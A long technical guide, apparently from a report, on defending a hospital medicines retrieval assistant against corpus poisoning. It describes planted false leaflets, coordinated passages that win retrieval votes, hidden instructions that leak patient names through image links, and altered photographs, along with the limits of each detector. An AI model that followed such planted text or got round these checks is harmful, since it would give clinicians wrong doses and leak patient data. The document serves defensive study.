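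*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two other retrieval defences, which change how the system compares a document with the question. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in different combinations, so that a few engineered words in one fragment have less influence. RAGMask hides short stretches of a document in turn. If hiding a stretch makes the document much less similar to the question, the software removes that stretch as suspicious and ranks the document again.

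Both methods reduced attack success with four retrievers and two collections of text. But the attacks in these tests used documents unrelated to the question, with words added to get them retrieved. A false leaflet about crushing a tablet is entirely on the subject, so it may have no suspicious fragment to dilute or remove.

### Answering from each passage separately

Normally the model reads all the retrieved passages together, and one false passage can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose isolating them. Their defence, RobustRAG, works in three steps:

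1. Give the model the question with one passage, and repeat for each of the others.
2. Discard every answer that amounts to "I don't know".
3. Combine the remaining answers.

When the possible answers are fixed, such as "yes" and "no", the third step is a majority vote. Suppose the nurse's question retrieves five passages. If two are planted and all three genuine ones say "do not crush", the attacker loses three votes to two, but with three planted passages the attacker wins by the same margin.

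Software can't count votes among free-text answers by matching their wording, because "do not crush" and "swallow whole" give the same advice in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next word.

With this vote, nothing the attacker writes can change the result if the winning answer's lead over the runner-up, counting only genuine passages, is larger than the number of planted passages. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38%. RobustRAG also cut the success rates of two kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%. Most of the experiments placed one planted passage among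 ten.

Splitting the passages requires the model to answer several times, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical for many working systems. Each passage must also be able to answer the question alone, but the answer a nurse needs may combine a warning from one leaflet with an alternative from another.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the detail. It also gets a separate answer from each passage, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives the generator those passages in full. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages.

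The next table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, one of which contained a planted instruction. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and the last three give another model's score out of 100 for short biographies.

| Defence | Questions, no attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth | Biographies, no attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth |
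|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG protected both tasks, but its biographies were much worse, presumably because keywords leave out so much information. ReliabilityRAG's performance barely dropped when there was no attack.

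Its use of rank suits a web search engine, where companies have spent decades making top rankings hard to manipulate. The hospital's retriever ranks by similarity, which an attacker can raise by repeating the question's wording, so in a tie, the higher-ranked group might be the planted one. Shen and colleagues also allow the operator to supply reliability scores, and the hospital could base these on its source tiers.

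ReliabilityRAG's guarantee applies when there are many passages and the attacker controls at most a fifth of them. It also requires the second model to make few mistakes. That model was right about 91% of the time on ordinary sentence pairs but only 70% of the time on deliberately difficult ones.

### When the planted passages agree

These defences assume that planted passages will be in the minority. An attacker can break that assumption by planting most of the few passages that the model reads, even if most of the corpus is genuine. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027; released in October 2026) tested an attacker who plants three passages for each question, worded differently but supporting the same false answer. The model reads five passages per question.

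At least one planted passage reached the model in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%. When at least one reached the model, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time. The voting defences reduced this only to 51.2%, and when there was no attack, they lowered the share of correct answers from 32.8% to 21.6%.

The 52.9% figure depends on a setup that favoured the attacker. Li and colleagues added the planted passages directly to a shortlist of 50, so the passages skipped the first stage of the search. When they put the passages in the corpus instead, all three reached the model in only 19.9% of cases. Voting worked somewhat better in this setup, reducing attack success from 51.3% to 41.7%.

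The study also tested a simplified form of both defences. Because the questions had short answers, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both simply chose the most common answer. With this rule, the model lost a third of its correct answers. But it had only seven billion parameters and got most questions wrong even without a defence, so this result is a poor guide to how much accuracy a stronger model would lose. In the test by Shen and colleagues, ReliabilityRAG lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

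Attack success under voting rose with the number of planted passages that got through, from 22.8% with one to 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two planted passages often won the vote despite being a minority of the five, because the genuine passages disagreed or didn't answer the question. If only one of the nurse's three genuine passages mentions crushing, two false leaflets beat it by two votes to one.

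Limiting the number of passages per source would help, because it could restrict an attacker with one account to a single vote. The limit needs to be combined with voting, because one planted passage can be enough when there is no defence. In a controlled version of the experiment without any defence, attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time with three planted passages and 48.4% with one.

### CoordGuard

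Li and colleagues propose their own remedy, CoordGuard, which looks for passages that are unusually similar to one another and to the question. It gives each pair of passages i and j a weight:

w(i, j) = sim(i, j) × min(sim(q, i), sim(q, j))

Here q is the question, and "min" takes the smaller of the two passages' similarities to it. If two planted passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.8 and 0.7 to the question, their weight is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If two passages on another subject also have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, but each has a similarity of 0.3 to the question, their weight is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

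The software links pairs whose weight is well above the median for that question. It scores each linked group by its size, its members' similarity to each other and their closeness to the question, then removes the highest-scoring group before the model reads anything. An operator can have the software remove that group every time or only when the group's score passes a threshold set using ordinary questions.

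| Defence | Correct without an attack (shortlist test) | Attack success (shortlist test) | Correct without an attack (corpus test) | Attack success (corpus test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% | 32.5% | 51.3% |
| Voting | 21.6% | 51.2% | 21.6% | 41.7% |
| CoordGuard, every time | 19.2% | 16.7% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| CoordGuard, above a threshold | 31.5% | 33.1% | 29.1% | 33.3% |

The two threshold results used different embedding models, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. Removing a group every time stops far more attacks than voting and loses a similar number of correct answers. With the threshold, the system keeps most of its correct answers but lets through about twice as many attacks.

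CoordGuard can't determine whether a passage is true. When it removes a group every time, it acts on about 90% of ordinary questions and deletes roughly half of the five passages. In 80% of the cases where this made an ordinary answer worse, the deleted group contained the only passages supporting the correct answer. The hospital would often have this problem, because three pieces of one genuine leaflet about crushing look much like a coordinated attack.

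Removing the false passages doesn't always restore the right answer. Among questions on which the attack had succeeded, CoordGuard led to the correct answer in 21.0% and to an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's in 60.8%. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the correct share to 40.2%, but the test didn't allow for planted passages among the replacements.

CoordGuard is weakest against a single planted passage, which forms no group. Attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage and 6.7% with two. Attackers who chose their wording to lower the group's score raised overall success only to about 23%, though the study included no attack optimised against the complete defended system. The operator must set the threshold again after changing the corpus, the retriever or the number of passages. Li and colleagues recommend combining CoordGuard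 with checks on where passages came from and what they claim.

In an ordinary language model, earlier passages can affect how the model represents later ones, so a false passage can affect how it reads a genuine one. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) describes a defence that blocks this influence between passages while letting the answer draw on all of them. The defence works best against a single planted passage. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and one planted passage among five, it reduced attack success from 41% to 17%. With two planted passages, it reduced attack success only from 52% to 39%.

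This method needs only one answer from the model, but the operator must be able to change the model's internal calculations. The hospital can't do that with a model it rents through a commercial cloud service. Dekel and colleagues also found that the method reduced accuracy when there was no attack, unless they gave the model a short round of extra training.

### Marking retrieved text as data

To keep the model from following hidden instructions, the operator can put markers around each retrieved passage and tell the model to treat everything inside them as material to quote, never as a command. *INFUSE* (2026) describes marking the trusted text instead, by putting the operator's task in brackets and telling the model to ignore instructions anywhere else.

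Marking off retrieved passages adds almost no overhead, but *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that carefully written content can weaken the boundary, because the model still processes the markers and the passage as one text. According to *CARI* (2026), defences that work against fixed attacks may fail when attackers adapt to them.

*INFUSE* also describes having a second model rewrite retrieved text as neutral facts, with numbers unchanged, to remove anything that sounds like an instruction. This is a bad fit for medicine leaflets because "Do not crush" could become "crushing is not usual", which a nurse might read as permission.

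Developers also train models to resist such instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) ran 935 existing instruction attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The attacks succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, even without an added defence. The result is encouraging, but the attacks were already public, and a new one might succeed more often.

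### Denying power to the model that reads

It is safer to assume that the model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction and to limit what can happen next. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools or change the plan. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy before carrying it out.

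Suppose the hospital later lets the assistant send messages, and a nurse asks it to send a leaflet's storage advice to her ward. The first model plans to find the leaflet, extract the advice and send it to that ward. A hidden instruction in the leaflet could corrupt the advice, but it couldn't add a new recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a rule that only allows or forbids email, under which an attacker could still send private data in a plausible message.

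Related designs include FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, which label data by how much the system should trust it, and Progent, which lets an operator set rules for each tool. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a drop in attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with Progent.

All these designs are much less effective against false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found that 23.1% of attacks using misleading data instead of instructions still succeeded against CaMeL with its normal policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that separation isn't enough because false data can end up in an action the user did request, such as a message that gives the wrong dose.

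This approach is also less flexible. Someone has to write the policies, and a plan made before reading the documents can't easily change in response to what they contain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove where data can flow.

The medicines assistant currently has no tools, and its main output is its answer. A policy that kept all untrusted data out of the answer would stop it from quoting leaflets. But the hospital can apply the principle by never giving one model both a supplier's leaflet and an incident report. When the safety team asks a question that needs both, one model answers from the leaflets, another answers from the reports, and the application shows the two answers side by side. The team then has to combine the information itself.

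### Blocking remote images and unknown links

The assistant can send data out only through the images and links it displays, so the hospital can close this channel without judging any text. The application removes every web address that the model writes. It builds each citation from the index record and shows only copies of pictures stored on the hospital's server. The browser should also block pictures from anywhere else, in case the application misses an address.

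The software should require the complete address to match one in the index. A list of approved websites would be weaker, because if an attacker controls a manufacturer's site, that site is already on the list, and the attacker can receive the stolen name at the end of an otherwise familiar address.

The hospital pays for extra storage, and nurses can no longer follow useful links that aren't in the index. In return, a hidden instruction can't send a patient's name to an outside server through the answer. It can still change the advice, and a curious employee can still read private details if the permission checks fail.

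### Which controls researchers have tested on images and recordings

| Control | Medium tested | Attack in the test |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, CoordGuard and blocking influence between passages | Text | False passages, and in some tests hidden instructions |
| RAGPart and RAGMask | Text | Documents altered so that the system retrieves them |
| CaMeL | Text in simulated office tasks | Hidden instructions and false data |
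| Giving the model three pictures instead of one | Images | An edited picture |
| Rotating, cropping or adding noise to stored pictures | Images | Finding out whether a picture is in the store |
| Changing the sample rate | Audio | A noise that carries a command, without a retriever |

None of these tests used video, and the two image controls gave only limited protection.

Permission checks, source limits and outbound blocking should work for every medium, because they depend on who supplied an item, who is asking or where data can go. Voting and CoordGuard depend on the content, so the hospital would have to test them again. CoordGuard could run on the embeddings of photographs, but it might delete all the genuine pictures of one manufacturer's packages because they look so similar. For voting on recordings, the hospital would need to count all the pieces of one briefing as a single vote,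 or a guest speaker could win by repeating a false dose.

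## Controls that detect an attack

Some false items will get past the upload review, the source tiers and the voting. A detector looks for signs of them in the stored corpus or among the passages retrieved for a question, then alerts a person or removes them. Its recall is the share of planted items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags.

### Why most alerts are false

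Suppose the hospital's corpus, once software has cut it into pieces, holds 1,000,000 items, and attackers planted 100 of them. A detector has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

planted items flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

clean items flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

precision = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

A pharmacist reviewing the alerts would find about 105 clean items for each planted one, so precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be about 0.9%. At ten minutes an item, the review would take almost 1,700 hours. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 49%.

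The hospital can instead check only the items the system retrieves for questions on high-severity subjects, such as doses and dilutions. Suppose the system retrieves 2,000 different items for these questions in a month, including 40 of the planted ones, since attackers write them to be retrieved. The same detector flags 38 planted items and about 20 clean ones, and the review takes ten hours. If the 2,000 included only two planted items, most alerts would be false again, but the review would take less than four hours. The planted items that nobody has retrieved stay in the corpus, but they haven't yet reached a reader.

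A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for retrieved passages, which tend to resemble the question and one another. At 10%, the review would take about 39 hours a month.

### Odd wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. The calculation starts with the average surprise per word:

surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word i | the words before it)

Here n is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave each one. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the surprise would be log 20, or 3.0, and the perplexity would be 20. A garbled passage might have a perplexity of 1,000.

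*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well perplexity detects attacks on general-knowledge questions. The paper's own detector, RAGuard, splits each passage in two and flags it if either half has unusually high perplexity or if the halves differ too much in perplexity. It also flags passages that are too similar to the question. The paper compares RAGuard with TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and then assesses them for signs of an attack. The table gives the results for one of the paper's sets of questions.

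| Detector | False passages missed | Planted instructions missed | Clean passages flagged when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 40.7% | 35.1% | 19.7% |
| Perplexity of short stretches | 29.2% | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 3.8% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| TrustRAG | 5.9% | 0% | 20.5% |

Splitting the passage helps because the attacker wrote its two parts differently. In these tests, software tuned the first part to match the retriever, which made it read oddly, while the second part was ordinary prose. A false leaflet that a supplier wrote from start to finish would not have this difference between its parts.

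The paper's account of its similarity rule is also hard to reconcile with its results. The paper sets the limit using 1,000 random texts, but a retriever picks the most similar passages out of millions, so nearly all retrieved passages should exceed the limit. The low false-alarm rate suggests that the researchers applied the rule differently.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, point out that false passages written by a language model are often more fluent than genuine web text. One of the three filters in their defence ignores fluency and looks for passages that open by repeating the question. Used alone, it reduced attack success from 67% to 4%. But when the attacker paraphrased the question, the filter removed almost nothing, and the retriever still found nearly all the planted passages. A hospital can use wording checks to catch careless attackers with little effort,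 but it shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that a leaflet is true.

### Items that match too many questions

In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, some items lie close to an unusually large number of others. Researchers call this hubness and the items hubs. Hubs occur naturally, but an attacker can also build one, as in path D. The detector that Habler and colleagues released in February 2026 scans an index for hubs, so the hospital could run it before a nurse asks anything. It works as follows:

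1. Create a set of test searches. The experiments used 10,000, half based on random items and half on the centres of groups of similar items.
2. Record the top 20 results of each search, with more credit for higher ranks and closer matches.
3. Score how far each item's hit rate lies above the median.
4. Check whether an item's hits come from many unrelated subjects, whether they persist when the searches change slightly, and whether the item has near-copies.
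5. Combine the scores, with the most weight on the hit rate, and rank the items.

Leaving out a constant, the score in step 3 is

z = (item's hit rate − median hit rate) / median distance from that median

Suppose the median item appears in 0.3% of searches, and items typically differ from that by 0.2 percentage points. An item that appears in 6.3% of searches scores (6.3 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 30. The score uses the median because a few extreme items barely change it, but they would raise an average and so look more normal.

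The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the ten ranked in the top ten, and all ten ranked in the top 20. In a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs ranked in the top five.

Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. In a test with ten of them and 15 harmless hubs that matched questions of every kind, none of the targeted hubs ranked in the top ten. The detector found all ten once the researchers limited the test searches to the target subject. The hospital should therefore run separate scans for subjects such as crushing tablets and preparing infusions.

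By default, the software labels the top 1% of items high risk, even if nobody has attacked the corpus, so a corpus of a million items produces 10,000 alerts. A fixed cut-off score may work better. In a scan of one million ordinary web passages, every passage scored below 10, while planted hubs in the smaller collections scored 13 to 17. But the researchers planted no hubs among the million passages, so they did not show that a hub would stand out as clearly there.

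The detector uses only embeddings, so it should also work on recordings, though the experiments didn't include any. It has an extra check for items that match searches in a different medium, but the paper doesn't report separate results for that check. Staff at the hospital only type their searches, so any photograph they retrieve would be a match from a different medium, and the check might flag ordinary photographs. The detector would also miss a false leaflet about one tablet, because an item that matches a single question is not a hub.

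### Passages that agree too closely

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), like CoordGuard, looks for planted passages that support one another. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-copies and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the most suspicious group, judged by size, compactness and closeness to the question. In tests on three sets of questions, attack success with GPT-4o and five planted passages per question fell from 23–40% to 0–8%.

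GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three, so two false leaflets could pass. It also deleted 36% of the genuine passages when the researchers added correct passages that made the same point in different words, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem with another detector, TRACE. It finds the words in each passage that most influence the model and raises an alert if the same words recur across passages. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. Where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, false alarms rose to 39%, although this test covered only 17 questions. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE for a first screening, because false alerts would outnumber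 real ones when attacks are rare. The hospital couldn't run TRACE on a rented model, because it needs access to the model's internal calculations.

The hospital should send alerts from this kind of detector to a pharmacist, who can check whether the passages come from independent companies. It should not let the software delete the passages.

### Effect on the answer

Software can also test directly whether a passage changes the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe a defence that shares its name with Cheng and colleagues' detector but works differently. After training the retriever to rank false passages lower, it has the model answer with all five passages and then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage i gets a score:

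Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answer based on all the passages and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that passage is removed. Suppose removing a false leaflet changes the answer from "yes, crush it" to "no", the two answers have a similarity of 0.4, and uncertainty falls by 0.2. The leaflet scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A passage that makes almost no difference might score 0.05. The software discards the highest-scoring passage.

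Attack success fell to zero in every completed test. But the attacks were weak even against a model with no defence, succeeding at most 10.1% of the time. Some conditions had as few as 33 questions open to attack, and zero successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 9%.

The method has weaknesses that matter for medicines. If two false leaflets agree, leaving out either one changes nothing, so neither scores highly. The method may also miss a change from eight hours to six because the answer's wording barely changes. And if only one genuine leaflet mentions crushing, leaving it out changes the answer a great deal, so the software may discard the best evidence. The hospital could instead use the score to show a pharmacist which passage an answer depends on. The test requires six answers per question, so it would make sense to reserve it for high-severity subjects.

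In the last filter in TRIS, the model answers the question without the retrieved passages, then compares each passage separately with that answer. The filter drops passages that clearly contradict the answer, unless they show evidence of a legitimate update. Against paraphrased attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

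In a hospital, this filter could remove a genuine leaflet with a newly lowered dose because the model learned the old dose in training. It could also keep a false leaflet presented as an update to an old warning, which is the method CorruptRAG uses. Bin Munir and colleagues tested the filter on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it dropped none of the 50 genuine passages. The test covered only questions the model had learned no answer to, so it doesn't show whether the filter would drop a genuine passage that contradicts an outdated answer.

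### Comparing one medium with another

The hospital's files often contain the same information twice, for instance in a photograph and its caption. Software can compare the two versions and report differences.

| Comparison | Example of an attack it could reveal | Likely cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Caption with image | The caption names a different drug | The caption describes what the drug does, which the picture can't show |
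| Second transcript with the first | Only one recogniser writes the false dose | The recognisers spell a drug's name differently |
| Subtitles with speech | The subtitles say 10 ml and the narrator says 100 ml | The subtitles shorten what the narrator says |
| Extracted text with visible text | The page's styling hides an instruction | The page contains menus or descriptions for blind readers |

The evidence for these checks is mostly indirect, because it comes from experiments on attacks.

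The simplest way to compare a caption with an image is to measure their similarity in a shared embedding space. Edemacu and Shokri designed their false captions to pass this test. The test is also too coarse for medicines, since "2 mg tablets" and "20 mg tablets" probably match a photograph of a box almost equally well. A better check is to ask a vision model a specific question, such as what strength the box shows, and compare the reply with the caption. Liang and colleagues' results support this approach, because models often left an edited detail out of general captions but detected it when asked about it.

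For speech, the second recogniser should have a different design from the first. On the recordings that Liao and colleagues altered, the recogniser they had targeted got about 75% of words wrong, while two others of a different design got about 40% wrong. The targeted recogniser's transcripts must therefore have differed from the others' on roughly 35% of words or more. On clean recordings, two recognisers with error rates near 5% would differ on about 10% of words at most. A 20% limit on disagreement would separate these cases, although the researchers did not test this comparison.

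A limit on the total number of differences would miss an attack that changes a single word. In a briefing of 1,500 words, a false dose could alter less than 0.1% of the words, while ordinary errors could cause more than 100 differences. The software should therefore report every difference in a number, a unit, a drug name or a word such as "not", and ignore the rest. This rule also suits subtitles, which rarely follow speech word for word. The hospital needs to check subtitles even though the assistant ignores subtitle files, because nurses read them on muted computers.

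Software compares extracted text with visible text by rendering the page or picture, reading it with OCR and looking for words that appear only in the extracted text. It should repeat the OCR on the smaller copy that the model receives, in case words appear only after resizing.

All these comparisons work only if the attacker changed just one version. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, the attacker forged the caption and the picture together so that they agreed. Such a pair may even match better than a genuine photograph with a careless caption. If a supplier uploads a photograph, a caption and a leaflet that all give the same wrong strength, their agreement doesn't confirm the figure, because all three came from the same company. To catch this, the hospital has to compare the upload with something the supplier doesn't control, such as the real package or a record from the medicines regulator.

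### Embedded instructions

A detector can find hidden instructions by searching for known phrases or by using a model trained to recognise such instructions. Phrase search takes little compute, but it flags many harmless texts and misses unusual wording, as it did in Google's study of web pages. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, TrustRAG missed at most 1.2% of planted instructions on each of three question sets, but it flagged more than half of the clean passages retrieved alongside those instructions.

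Leaflets are full of commands to patients and nurses, so the hospital's detector should look for text addressed to an AI system, or text about links, images or how to write an answer. It should check captions, OCR output and transcripts as well as documents. It would still miss an altered sound or picture that steers the model without words.

Another check tests whether a new item changes the model's behaviour. Software gives the model the item along with a simple task, such as repeating a code word, and raises an alert if the model does something else. This check would not detect an instruction that takes effect only when a nurse asks about a particular drug.

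Habler and colleagues plan to add a scan for malicious content in the hubs their detector finds. This would save work, since an instruction in a hub could affect far more answers than one in a page the system rarely retrieves.

### Test questions with known answers

The hospital can also test the whole system every night. Pharmacists write 200 questions with approved answers. Software submits the questions to the assistant and compares the answers, retrieved items and citations with the approved versions. A new item near the top of the retrieval results can reveal an attack before any answer changes.

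Answers can also vary from day to day without an attack. If each answer had a 2% chance of being wrong, 200 questions would cause about four false alerts a night. If the software asked each question three times and raised an alert only when at least two answers were wrong, there would be about one false alert every four nights. This assumes the errors are independent, but a question that is always difficult for the assistant will keep failing until someone finds out why.

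How much the test can catch depends on how widely an attack spreads. If a planted item corrupts a share p of all questions, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen test questions reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 questions, an item that corrupts 1% of answers has an 87% chance of being found, but one that corrupts 1 in 10,000 has only a 2% chance. Scheduled questions are therefore likely to reveal a hub but unlikely to reveal a false leaflet about one rare drug. The hospital can improve its chances by choosing questions about the drugs and procedures where a mistake would do the most harm. It should replace some of the questions each week with ones that staff have recently asked, and keep the list out of the corpus and away from suppliers.

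## Responding to an incident and keeping evidence

A pharmacist asks the assistant what strength of tablet comes in a certain package. The assistant answers 2 mg and shows a supplier's photograph, but the box in her hand is labelled 20 mg, so she reports the answer. Somebody has altered the photograph, as in path B. The hospital has to find out who else received the wrong strength, which it can do only if it was already keeping the right records.

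### From report to repair

1. Confirm the error. A second pharmacist compares the photograph with a real package. If nobody can find a package within a few minutes, the team carries on anyway, because it can reverse a quarantine but can't take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed.
2. Preserve the evidence. Software copies the photograph, everything made from it and the logged answer to a store that the assistant can't search.
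3. Quarantine the photograph and its copies, so that no search can return them, and pause uploads from the supplier's account.
4. Clear the caches, which hold recent answers and search results that the system reuses to save time.
5. Find every answer that used the photograph or anything made from it.
6. Warn the people who received those answers, starting with cases where a patient may already have taken the drug.
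7. Correct the source. The pharmacist photographs the real package, and the supplier investigates how its file changed.
8. Restore normal service once the assistant answers the original question correctly and staff have checked the account's other uploads.
9. Add the question, in several wordings, to the nightly test.

A short general warning to all wards should go out after step 1, because step 5 may take hours.

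These invented figures show why step 5 needs more than a search for citations. The photograph was in the corpus for 40 days. The model received it for 60 questions and cited it in 22 of the answers. Another nine answers used a stored summary of the manufacturer's packages, which software had written partly from the photograph. A search for citations would find only 22 of the 69 answers that need checking. Many will be harmless, such as those about storage. For the rest, the team compares the time of each answer with the dispensing records, since a question often doesn't name the patient.

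### What survives when someone deletes the file

Deleting the photograph from the file store may have no effect on the answers, because the assistant searches and reads material made from it.

| What survives | What can still happen | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Caption or text read from the picture | The retriever finds the words "2 mg" and the model repeats them | Removes all text made from the file |
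| Embedding | The photograph's entry still takes a place in the results | Removes the entry and confirms that searches no longer return it |
| Smaller copy made for the model | The model still sees the false label | Removes every resized version |
| Stored summary | The false strength appears under another document's name | Writes the summary again from checked sources |
| Saved answer | The next person to ask gets the old reply | Clears the cache |
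| Backup | A later repair of the index brings the photograph back | Applies the list of quarantined items after every restoration |

A false briefing likewise leaves a transcript. The hospital can find all these pieces if each one carries the identifier of the file it came from. Software can then start from the photograph and follow the links to its caption, then to any summary that used the caption, and so on.

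Copies that arrived separately have no such link. An exact copy has the same hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents), but saving the picture again at a different quality changes the hash. The team therefore also searches for pictures with similar embeddings. A pharmacist checks the results, because genuine photographs of neighbouring products look much alike. Reading the captions isn't enough to clear a picture, since captions often don't reflect edits like those of Liang and colleagues.

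### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The pharmacist saw the photograph beside the answer, so she knew where to look. Often a reader knows only that an answer is wrong, and someone has to work out which retrieved item caused the error.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which traces a poisoning attack using only the question, the wrong answer and the corpus. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one tries to induce the wrong answer. It sets aside the passages that do, then retrieves and checks replacements until it has five that pass.

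RAGForensics relies on a correct error report, because the language model has to ignore whether the answer is true. If someone reported a correct answer as wrong, the method would flag the genuine leaflets that support it, and a malicious employee could use this to get them removed. A pharmacist should confirm the error before anyone runs the trace.

After the trace, the operator removes the flagged passages and asks the question again. If the system gives the same wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fault lies with the model rather than an attack. A different answer suggests an attack but is weaker evidence, because removing a genuine leaflet with a misprint would also change the answer.

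Some attacks make the system refuse to answer, and RAGForensics handles these badly. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that it missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages in such attacks on two sets of questions, because instructions in those passages misled the language model that was judging them. After the researchers removed what it had flagged, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five sets of questions. Their own method, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for its opinion of each passage:

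1. Rank the corpus by similarity to the question and answer the question from one batch of five passages at a time. Stop when half the batches tested don't produce the wrong answer. If the first batch produces it and the second doesn't, ten passages remain as suspects.
2. Score each suspect on its similarity to the question, on how well it helps a small model predict the question's wording, and on how likely it makes the wrong answer. Put the three scores on one scale and average them.
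3. Split the suspects into two groups by score and label the higher group as planted.

Removing the passages that RAGOrigin flagged reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less. However, step 3 always labels some passages as planted, even if nobody has attacked the system, so the hospital would need separate evidence of an attack.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method for finding the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It starts from a log of what the model received, hides one passage at a time, reruns the model and identifies which omission does most to remove the wrong answer. It then repeats the process with sentences and phrases inside that passage. An investigator could use it to find one false line in an otherwise accurate leaflet.

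| Method | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 97.4–99.6% | Passages correctly labelled as planted or genuine, in three attacks on three sets of questions |
| RAGOrigin | 97–100% | The same, in nine attacks on two sets of questions |
| RAGCharacter | 0.86–0.98 on one set of questions, 0.69–0.96 on the other | Overlap between the words it marked and the planted words, where 1 is perfect (F1) |

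Tests of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin normally used five planted passages per question, enough to fill all five places in the model's input, whereas the hospital is looking for one photograph. RAGForensics also depends on its judging model. When Chen and colleagues ran it with three small open models, it detected 85% to 99% of attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question.

RAGCharacter's scores cover only wrong answers that matched a planted claim. It first searches the retrieved text for the wrong answer's wording, and Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may favour attacks that state the false answer openly. RAGCharacter might do much worse on a leaflet that implies a wrong dose without giving a number. GPT-5-mini, one of the six models tested, declined to answer at least 88% of the questions under attack, so the results for that model rest on few cases.

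All three studies used only text, but the hospital can also rerun the model to test the photograph. Using the logged input, the team asks the question ten times with the photograph, ten times without it and ten times with the printed strength covered. If the answer is "2 mg" nine times in the first set and never in the other two, the label is almost certainly the cause. The repetitions allow for ordinary variation in the answers.

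Running the model on a logged input doesn't show whether the repair worked. As Cui and Liu point out, the live system may retrieve different passages after the operator rebuilds the index. The team therefore also has to ask the live system the same question.

### The record behind each answer

The hospital saves a record each time the assistant answers.

| Field | What the hospital stores | How an investigator uses it |
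|---|---|---|
| Time | When the question arrived and the answer appeared | To match the answer with dispensing records |
| Question | The exact words | To ask it again |
| User's permissions | An account code and what that account could see at the time | To contact the reader and check for a leak |
| Retrieved items | Each item's identifier, version, file hash and rank, and whether the model received it | To find every answer that used a bad item |
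| Derived text | The caption, transcript or extracted text that the model read | To find errors introduced during conversion |
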